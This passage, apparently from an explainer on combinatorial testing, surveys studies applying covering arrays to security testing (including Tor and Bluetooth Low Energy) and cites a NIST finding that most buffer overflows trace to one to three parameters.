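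Security testing has the longest record of such work. Simos, Leithner and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Security Testing*, review ten years of using high-strength covering arrays to find vulnerabilities and other faults, and discuss where the approach may suit today's more complex security problems. *On Combinatorial Security Testing for the Tor Anonymity Network Client* (Simos, Garn and colleagues, 2024) argues that arrays can strengthen existing tests for Tor, software that hides who is communicating with whom, and calls its case study results promising. *Bluetooth Low Energy Security Testing with Combinatorial Methods* gives the main argument against relying on fuzzing alone, which is that fuzzing depends on chance and may miss faults.

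But high strength isn't always necessary. NIST reviewed more than 3,000 reports of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. A single parameter appeared to cause more than 90% of the overflows, and two or three together caused the rest. For these flaws, a team should probably start by fuzzing each argument or testing its boundaries, for example with a very long event title, and then use a covering array for the remaining few.
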